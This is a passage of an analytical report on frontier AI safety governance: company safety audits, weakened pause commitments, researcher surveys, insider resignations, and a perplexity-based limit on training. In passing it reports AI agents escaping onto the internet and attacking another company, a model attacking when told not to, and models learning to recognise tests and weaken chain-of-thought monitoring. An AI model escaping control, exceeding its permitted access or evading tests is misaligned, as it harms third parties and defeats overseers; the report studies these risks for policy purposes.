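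Stelling and colleagues reasonably answer that a company that commits to a number, even a poor one, cannot quietly relax its standards later, because outsiders will see the number change. They also call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores are therefore better for comparing companies, or one company's successive policies, than for judging how far any company falls short of safety.

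### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover not only frameworks but also watermarks, privacy, military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within a subject, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

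| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | not scored |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | 16% |
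| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | not scored |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | not scored |

The numbers are more informative than the letters, which round down. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 and xAI missed a D− by 0.05.

"Existential safety" means readiness to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The top grade in this category was D+, which every table in the Future of Life Institute's full report gives to Anthropic and OpenAI. A table in the two-page summary also shows D+ as the best grade. The full report, the summary and the institute's web page all state that no company exceeds C−, which is not strictly false but makes the result sound slightly better than it was.

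According to the reviewers, even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", and outscored the others only through their research and their support for outside researchers. The survey asked companies whether they had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai answered yes. The companies and the reviewers evidently mean different things by a plan. OpenAI, for example, pointed to a general description of its approach and a blog of research in progress. A research programme is sensible when nobody knows the answer, but it is only a plan to look for a method of control.

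One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". This criticism is closer to the capability view than to a charge of neglect, since it suggests that the problem is beyond the planner's ability to solve. A reviewer who believes that no current method could control a superhuman system will give a poor grade to any plan for building one, however careful the plan is. The existential safety grades therefore reflect both the companies' diligence and the difficulty of the problem, which need to be judged separately.

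The choice of reviewers matters for the same reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of openly downloadable models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had published no safety framework.

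The two audits agree on the leading companies, but they are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for its framework grades. The audits disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to having read only the frameworks. Meta's written commitments are more detailed, while Google DeepMind does better in a broader assessment that counts its research and published test results.

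### From a promise to pause to a promise to consider it

A commitment to pause development would demand more sacrifice from a developer than any other part of its safety framework. In SaferAI's audit, four companies scored 50% for their pause commitments and none scored higher, though the four commitments differed in strength. OpenAI committed to halt further development at its highest capability threshold, and Anthropic to pause training of more capable models. Meta would stop only if its model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

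Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 2025, which already included an exception to its safeguard requirements. If another developer had built something equally dangerous without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

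Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the policy depend much more on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say the policy moved from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of one.

The rewritten policy also added obligations. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months and disclose in it any safety goals it has missed. If a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic removes important information before publishing, at least one outside expert must review a version with only legally necessary redactions.

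Anthropic's reasoning about small increments is sound for some dangers. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second one adds little. Loss of control is different, because each company's system adds a separate chance of disaster. If three companies each carry an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 14.3%. If one of them stops, that chance falls to about 9.8%, a reduction of nearly a third.

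A pause by a careful company could still do harm if it let a careless one win the race, as in Armstrong and his co-authors' model. A company that makes this argument should have to show that its own lead makes the outcome safer.

The reviewers object mainly to the effect of every company adopting such clauses. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every company may lower its safeguards to match a less careful competitor, the least careful developer can release all the others from their promises. The panel found that OpenAI's framework of April 2025 leaves room for similar adjustments, that Google DeepMind has in effect voided earlier pause commitments, and that Meta has weakened its own.

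Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, goes further. He states on the Future of Life Institute's web page that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks allow a company to proceed with weaker safeguards under certain conditions, which is worrying, but they don't establish that companies plan to release demonstrably unsafe systems.

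During the same months, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on companies in several countries stopping together, on terms that everyone could verify. That condition is reasonable in a race, but nobody can satisfy it because the companies did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

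### Learning or drift

Barkett and colleagues propose a two-part test for whether a company's revisions to its safety plan reflect learning or drift, but they do not apply it. A revision prompted by new safety information suggests learning, while one prompted by a competitor's move suggests drift. A company that is learning should also make its capability thresholds stronger or more precise, whereas a drifting company should make its wording more permissive and further entrench clauses about competitors.

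The change to Anthropic's pause commitment fits both parts of drift. It depends on competitors' progress, not on any finding that Anthropic's models had become less dangerous, and a clause that once allowed an exception now helps to decide the main question. The new duties to report risks are evidence against drift, since they make it easier for outsiders to catch later backsliding. However, they do not make up for the weaker promise to pause, since a company could keep publishing excellent risk reports until a disaster happened.

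In the other case, from Stelling and colleagues, the two parts of the test lead to opposite conclusions. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber skills. In August it published the final framework without the thresholds.

This revision may have been a response to safety information, because a model had just crossed a threshold, but it made the policy more permissive. xAI may have had a good reason, such as tests that overstated the danger, but then one would expect it to explain the problem and set a better threshold. The sequence resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, which did not depend on competition. A researcher who looked only for responses to competitors would miss it, and one who looked only for responses to new safety information might count it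 as learning.

A company may also revise a policy simply to comply with a law. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out. The current policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all date from April 2026. The companies may have been copying one another or preparing for the same laws.

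Anyone who applies the test to the full record must guard against coincidence. If competitors' important releases come at random, once every three weeks on average, about 76% of all dates fall within 30 days after a release, so most revisions will seem to follow a competitor's move whatever caused them. Researchers should list the relevant releases, incidents and legal deadlines before looking at the revisions, then check whether the revisions cluster around one kind of event more than chance would predict. They would also need companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, which Stelling and colleagues found lacking.

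### Promises that outsiders can check

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list twelve that had done so and six that had not, so a third of those listed had broken their promise. Two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in mid-2026.

Keeping the promises in a framework is harder, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has kept them. In one clear breach, xAI released Grok 4 without the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing those results. In the institute's survey, Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented, while Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented without listing what was missing. OpenAI answered that implementation was still in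 progress, a year after it published the current version. No independent party checked these answers, and an auditor who took them at face value would penalise OpenAI for candidly giving the least flattering one.

An audit can also miss a danger when a developer's answers are accurate. OpenAI told the institute that it monitored all its standard internal coding agents for signs of misconduct. This may well have been true, but the monitoring did not cover research runs like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but the reviewers could not have known this, and OpenAI shared the top grade for risk assessment.

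Auditors criticised OpenAI because outside testers finished examining a model only after many OpenAI staff were already using it, which left the period of internal use largely unexamined. An audit of documents can therefore find a gap in a company's precautions, but it cannot determine what problems that gap has already allowed.

### Staff, computing power and money

Companies reveal even less about what they spend on safety. The institute's survey asked how many full-time technical staff worked in each company's safety research teams. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on the safety of current products. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none gave a headcount. Outsiders cannot use these answers to calculate the share of staff who work on safety at any of the three leading developers.

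Safety work is hard to measure partly because some of it also serves commercial goals. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company using a broad definition could count everyone who does this as safety staff. The survey asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, but too few supplied numbers for the distinction to help.

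The largest sum in the survey is a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with OpenAI. It covers both medical research and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research. In March 2026 the foundation pledged to spend at least $1 billion within a year. It has not said how it will divide the money between medicine and AI, so the amount that will go to safety is unknown. The pledge also gives no information about the company's own budget.

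In late 2026, OpenAI reportedly shifted 5 to 10% of its computing power to safety work, and Anthropic reassigned more than 100 staff. Neither figure includes what the company already devoted to safety. If Anthropic had 4,000 employees, 100 would be 2.5% of them, but if all 100 came from a research staff of 1,000, they would be 10% of its researchers. Gan's model of a race offers a rough comparison for computing power. His racing companies spend 5% on safety, and he modelled an increase to 25%. OpenAI's shift would be substantial compared with that 5%, but smaller than the 20-point increase.

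These transfers support the neglect view in one respect, since a company that can move 100 people to safety work after a run of incidents could presumably have moved some of them before. Headcounts don't show whether those people will solve the problems they have been given.

Published research is no better a measure of effort. The index records whether a company publishes relevant safety research, not what share of its research this makes up. Even an exact share could mislead, because companies choose what to publish. A company that stopped publishing its capabilities work would raise the proportion of its published research devoted to safety without doing any more safety research.

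### Good scores and serious incidents

Better planning does not seem to be enough to prevent accidents. xAI's poor marks fit the episode of the Grok images, but Anthropic and OpenAI lead both audits, and their models carried out most of the known break-ins of 2026. This does not show that planning is useless, because the two companies build some of the most capable models, subject them to the most dangerous tests and have disclosed more than most about what went wrong. Their precautions may be better than their competitors' and still leave more risk, because they have more risk to contain.

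The study of American reactors could partly separate these influences because different companies ran similar reactors for 16 years. Auditors of AI developers have no such comparison. To learn how well a safety framework works, they would need companies that had similarly capable models but took different precautions, and a count of incidents and near misses that did not depend on who chose to look for them.

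Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between 18% and 54% could make developers substantially safer, assuming better frameworks reduce risk. How much they reduce it depends on whether the safeguards hold against the models they are meant to contain, which the scores in the two audits do not reflect.

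## Surveys, open letters and insiders' testimony

When a document doesn't show whether a safeguard will hold, readers can ask the people who build and study the models. Thousands of researchers have answered surveys, more than a thousand have signed an open letter, and a few have resigned publicly. Most who speak up call the danger serious, but they say much less about whether better planning would remove it.

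### What 1,580 researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before any of the incidents described above. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

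In the survey's most quoted question, researchers estimate how likely it is that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round, in which the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In the new round, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points, so opinion probably shifted less than the median suggests. If most people answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The question also covers permanent disempowerment, so the 10% figure is not the median estimate of the risk of extinction alone.

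Of the respondents, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. This does not distinguish the two views, and neither did the calls for more research in 2014. The answers about pace are more informative. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third wanted more safety research without a slowdown, which is close to what the neglect view recommends.

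Respondents worried most about what people would do with AI. When asked about scenarios for the next 30 years, 83% reported substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and roughly 70% about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% reported that level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

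### Who replied, and to which question

With a reply rate of 10%, self-selection could have skewed the results substantially. About half of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question, roughly 760, put the chance at 10% or more. They account for less than 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues checked the 2023 round for this bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they compared, but it doesn't show whether worried people within each group were more likely to reply.

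Some sceptics stayed away from the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader attributes part of the critics' distrust to misunderstandings that made the method look weaker than it is.

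An event at Harvard about AI and extinction shows how far self-selection can shift answers. Its organisers asked the audience a lightly adapted version of the question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. This is an extreme case, because people who attend such an event are a much more selected group than people who answer an email.

The wording of a question can change survey answers substantially. The AI Impacts respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Since phrasing can move their forecasts by 56 years, their estimates of extinction risk are probably imprecise too.

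Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", without suggesting any answers. Karanam, who coded most of the replies, reports that 3% named existential risk, 11% malicious use and 9% misinformation. The two surveys' results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something that seems certain.

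Neither survey provides much information about frontier developers. AI Impacts thinks their staff are probably under-represented in its sample because these companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on.

### The choice nobody has put to the experts

No published survey appears to ask respondents to choose between poor planning and capability itself as the main source of danger. The closest is a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 37.9% named human misuse as the biggest risk of the next ten years, 28.2% structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4% misaligned systems. A respondent who blames careless companies could have picked any of these.

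*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes both kinds of cause among the risks it assesses. It is a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their ratings. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Both "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" were among the five risks they expected to do the most severe harm by 2030.

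The experts then rated the risks again, assuming that people had adopted cost-effective mitigations. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that five risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These included dangerous capabilities but not competitive dynamics. This gives the capability view only limited support, because environmental harm and unemployment also stayed above 10%, and neither requires an AI that can outwit the people controlling it. The threshold for a catastrophe was also fairly low, at $100 billion in losses, which is what a bad hurricane season can cost.

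The experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with these risks. Slattery, who co-wrote the study, told MIT Sloan that competition leaves AI companies little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety. The panel did not vote on this explanation.

National security specialists gave a similarly mixed answer. *AI and the Future of National Security* describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in which 72% put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. The title of IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, favours the neglect view, but the phrase echoes one respondent's written comment.

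Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters estimated the risk under specific scenarios of AI progress, partly to isolate how much risk rapid progress adds. The institute could easily design a better question by asking about each scenario again, this time supposing that every developer is as careful as the most careful one is today. If forecasters thought that such care would remove most of the risk under slow progress but little of it under rapid progress, they would be endorsing the strong form of the capability view. Their answers would still be guesses, but they would bear directly on whether the risk comes from neglect or from capabilities.

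### What insiders blame

Employees of a frontier AI developer know better than outsiders whether a manager shortened a test or ignored a warning, but they have less of an advantage in predicting whether anyone can control a system that does not exist yet. Their testimony should therefore be strongest on neglect, at least when it is specific.

Three employees left OpenAI in 2024 with concerns about its approach to safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team meant to find ways of controlling systems smarter than people, resigned in May. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do. Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. William Saunders,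 who had worked on Leike's team, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he was not defending the budget of his own safety team. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of irresponsibility, for different reasons. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first".

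If Coxon is right about Anthropic, a better understanding of the danger would not change what the company does. The company he describes is more like the racing developers in Armstrong's model, who know the risk and take it anyway, than like Vaughan's engineers, who came to believe that the shuttle was safe.

Several colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But he said the risk from present models was low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s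 human extinction warning* (2026).

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that more than two dozen sources had described unreleased models as possibly too unsafe to release. Even if all of them were employees, they would be less than 1% of the staff at companies that employ thousands, and anonymous sources may be repeating one another. Their claim is also ambiguous evidence of neglect, because a company that holds back a model its staff think unsafe is taking a precaution, though only against the dangers of release.

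| Speaker | Complaint about conduct | Complaint about control |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 and 2026 | He could not trust OpenAI to act responsibly | Probably nobody would control a superintelligence |
| Saunders, 2024 | OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigour | Nobody knows how to keep such systems safe and under control |
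| Coxon, 2026 | OpenAI underrates the stakes; Anthropic races despite them | The companies are building superhuman systems they cannot fully control |
| Hubinger, 2026 | None in the statements quoted here | Future models could kill everyone |
| Axios's sources, 2026 | None in the main claim | Unreleased models may be too unsafe to release |

Most of those who resigned made both complaints, but the second, "Nobody knows how to control these systems", does not always support the capability view. It could mean that institutions have neglected the problem or that the problem is impossible to solve, and Mowshowitz's "There Is No Plan" is equally ambiguous. Saunders leaned towards neglect, telling the senators that key members of the team working on the problem had left after struggling to get resources.

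Insiders also disagree about how far the race excuses the companies. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that no single company or country could solve the problem alone. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop unilaterally. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports this. It covers interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees.

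### Estimates that do not measure the same thing

The probabilities that insiders give are hard to combine because they differ in timeframe and conditions. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Hubinger's is above 10% within ten years. Irving's is about 50%, with no stated period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

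Spread evenly over time, Hubinger's 10% comes to about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% to about 33% a year. Williams's condition explains some of the gap, and Hubinger's figure is a minimum. Even so, two people who work on frontier models seem to differ by a factor of up to thirty.

The recurring estimate of 10% is also weak evidence, because people who talk to one another and pick round numbers will often pick the same one. It is the median in the AI Impacts survey and the minimum that both Hubinger and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind give. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

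### Letters that either side could sign

More than 1,250 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, including researchers and executives at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of the whole frontier. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes this wording but describes it more strongly, saying that the signatories begged the US government to slow AI down.

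The letter does not attribute the risk to careless companies or to uncontrollable models, so people who hold either view could sign it. Those worried about neglect could sign to get time for planning, and those worried about capabilities to get the means to stop. Some signatories stressed the speed of progress, including Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, who wrote that AI was advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

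Open letters gain signatures by leaving out what signatories disagree about. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement, signed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among others, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without specifying how AI might cause extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined senior figures at Microsoft and Meta in a letter about AI-derived bioweapons. They called for more safeguards, which suggests they think safeguards can work. But bioweapons are a danger from human misuse, and the signatories may think differently about loss of control.

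Signatures on an open letter show that a worry is respectable inside the companies, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the people who read the letter and decided not to sign.

### Silence and money

The people who speak are a selected group. Palisade approached potential interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. It had published 12 of its 22 recorded interviews. Those who stay silent may be unworried or afraid of the consequences of speaking.

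When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not enforce such agreements. In June 2024 he, William Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter arguing that whistleblower laws did not protect them enough, because those laws cover reports of illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal.

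In late 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and urges staff to speak out, says that OpenAI gave the three different, weak reasons in simultaneous meetings. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust but did not specify it, and the Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since a company that trains dangerous models has to keep some secrets. Either way, other employees will probably be more careful about whom they talk to, which makes their silence less reassuring to outsiders.

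An employee with shares loses money if a warning frightens regulators or customers, but may gain if investors take it as proof that the product is powerful. Coxon anticipated that suspicion and insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of Palisade's interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Critics also have financial interests, since they sell books and raise donations. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the future.

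After Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for an industry slowdown and announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. One day's trading proves little, and the report does not explain why investors bought, but the rise counts against the assumption that talk of danger must be costly for a company.

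The companies have mostly responded to their critics by agreeing with them. According to a Bloomberg article republished by Insider.gr, after Coxon's resignation Altman told staff that he was open to slowing down, and Amodei publicly called for a slower pace. Such agreement means little until someone compares it with what the company does, as Wiblin does for Anthropic. He says that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt a model's training, and any order would lapse after 45 days. Anthropic defended the draft at length and promised to revise part of it, while Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed this to communication.

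### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Outside investigators with access to a company's records can avoid some of these problems because they do not have to wait for an employee to come forward. In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic based on internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

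WPXI also describes this more broadly, as Anthropic "developing its AI systems about twice as quickly". METR's own claim is limited to well-specified tasks, where people can say in advance what success looks like. Models may be improving more slowly at work that calls for judgement about what to attempt. The estimate also covers only what the models can do, not whether they tend to misbehave or whether Anthropic's safeguards are keeping up. Anthropic invited the reviewers, though it is unlikely to have expected this finding to reassure anyone.

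Unlike most of the testimony, METR's estimate bears on whether safety work can keep up with capabilities. Suppose a developer needs six months to study a model before it understands the risks. At the new pace, its models improve as much in those six months as they would have in a year at the old pace, so the same diligence leaves its understanding further behind. A six-week delay likewise holds back twice as much progress as it would have a year earlier, but gives safety researchers the same six weeks. They gain ground only if AI also speeds up their work, which METR's estimate does not cover.

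## How each view shapes research priorities and policy

People who attribute AI risk to institutional neglect want to make AI companies more careful, while those who attribute it to capabilities want to find out what models can do and stop development before models gain abilities that nobody can contain. Most serious proposals now do some of both. But safety staff, legislators' time and public attention are limited, so one aim has to take priority, and a policy designed for one view can fail badly if the other is right.

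### Research priorities

| Priority | Favoured by | Evidence it acts on | How it fails if the other view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of safety plans | Neglect view | Copying competitors' best provisions would raise the median framework from 18% to 54% | Scores rise, but the safeguards still fail against a stronger model |
| Incident reporting | Neglect view | OpenAI took 55 days to connect its agents' first escape with an attack on another company | The first serious failure may leave nobody able to use the report |
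| Protected dissent | Neglect view | Engineers warned NASA the night before the *Challenger* launch | Insiders can report a skipped test, but not a danger that nobody has noticed |
| Safety staff with power to stop work | Neglect view | OpenAI's responders let a test continue after the alert of 27 June | Staff have the power but the model gives them no reason to use it |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Capability view | GPT-6 Astra broke through defences that had always stopped GPT-5.6 Sol | Managers read the results and release the model anyway |
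| Limits on training | Capability view | OpenAI's agents found a new flaw within hours of a repair | Society loses the benefits, and companies stay careless with permitted models |
| Alignment research | Capability view | Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when explicitly told not to | Good methods exist, and companies do not use them |

Most of the neglect view's priorities are cheap and quick to carry out. A company can protect dissenters or give its responders a stop button within weeks, whereas alignment research may take years and may not succeed. That is a good reason to take the quick measures first, even for someone who thinks they will not be enough.

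Governments are not far along with either list. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that at most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. At most seven had a fairly stable capacity to control what deployed systems may do. The assessment relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

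Incident reporting is probably the best place to start for anyone unsure which view is right. Reports that covered missing precautions and earlier models' behaviour would gradually show whether good precautions become less effective as models improve. Tests for dangerous abilities are also useful under either view, but only if someone is required to act on the results.

### A limit tied to perplexity

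On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits to how capable their models may become. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, then

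log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores OpenAI published. The last column converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

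| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| "Transformative" skills in cybersecurity and mathematics | below 0.8 | 45% or more |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further such skills | about 0.68 to 0.7 | 50–51% |

Pachocki's argument starts from the observation that this score falls smoothly while new abilities appear suddenly. OpenAI could not predict at which score a particular ability would appear. Pachocki expects more new abilities in the next range but does not know what they will be, and he warned that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A limit on general predictive skill would also hold back abilities that tests miss because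 their designers did not think of them.

That is a real advantage, and it addresses the weakness AISI admitted when it called unprecedented failures an open problem. But the evidence for it is a handful of data points from one company, OpenAI, which matched the abilities to the scores afterwards. The models also differed in more than perplexity, so the scores do not show that perplexity alone produced the new abilities.

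Developers would stop at the agreed limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He expects current methods of checking models to become less effective, and models to get better at recognising tests. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* adds that he thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, which might speed up capabilities more than safety.

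Comparing companies' models is difficult because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.61. The second would appear to have gone well past the 0.68–0.7 range, although it predicts the passage no better than the first. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing their losses per token directly would mislead in the same way.

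Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion, but it would not help with the choice of text. OpenAI took its figures from its own internal code, which other companies do not have, and a model trained mostly on code would score better on it than an equally able model trained mostly on prose. An independent body could keep a secret collection of texts and run every company's model on it, but nobody has named such a body. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the companies' scores are not directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy.

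The more serious problem is that perplexity misses much of the ability models gain after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering the score. A developer could therefore stop at 0.71, keep the promise, and go on improving the model by other means. Pachocki also proposes using "other measurements", and the checkpoints would have to depend heavily on them. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, would rather base the checkpoints on what a model does in an isolated environment, including whether it respects limits on its access, because perplexity cannot show what an agent will do with access to someone's systems.

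Perplexity also has a floor above zero, since some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so a limit set a few hundredths too low could allow much more capable models than intended.

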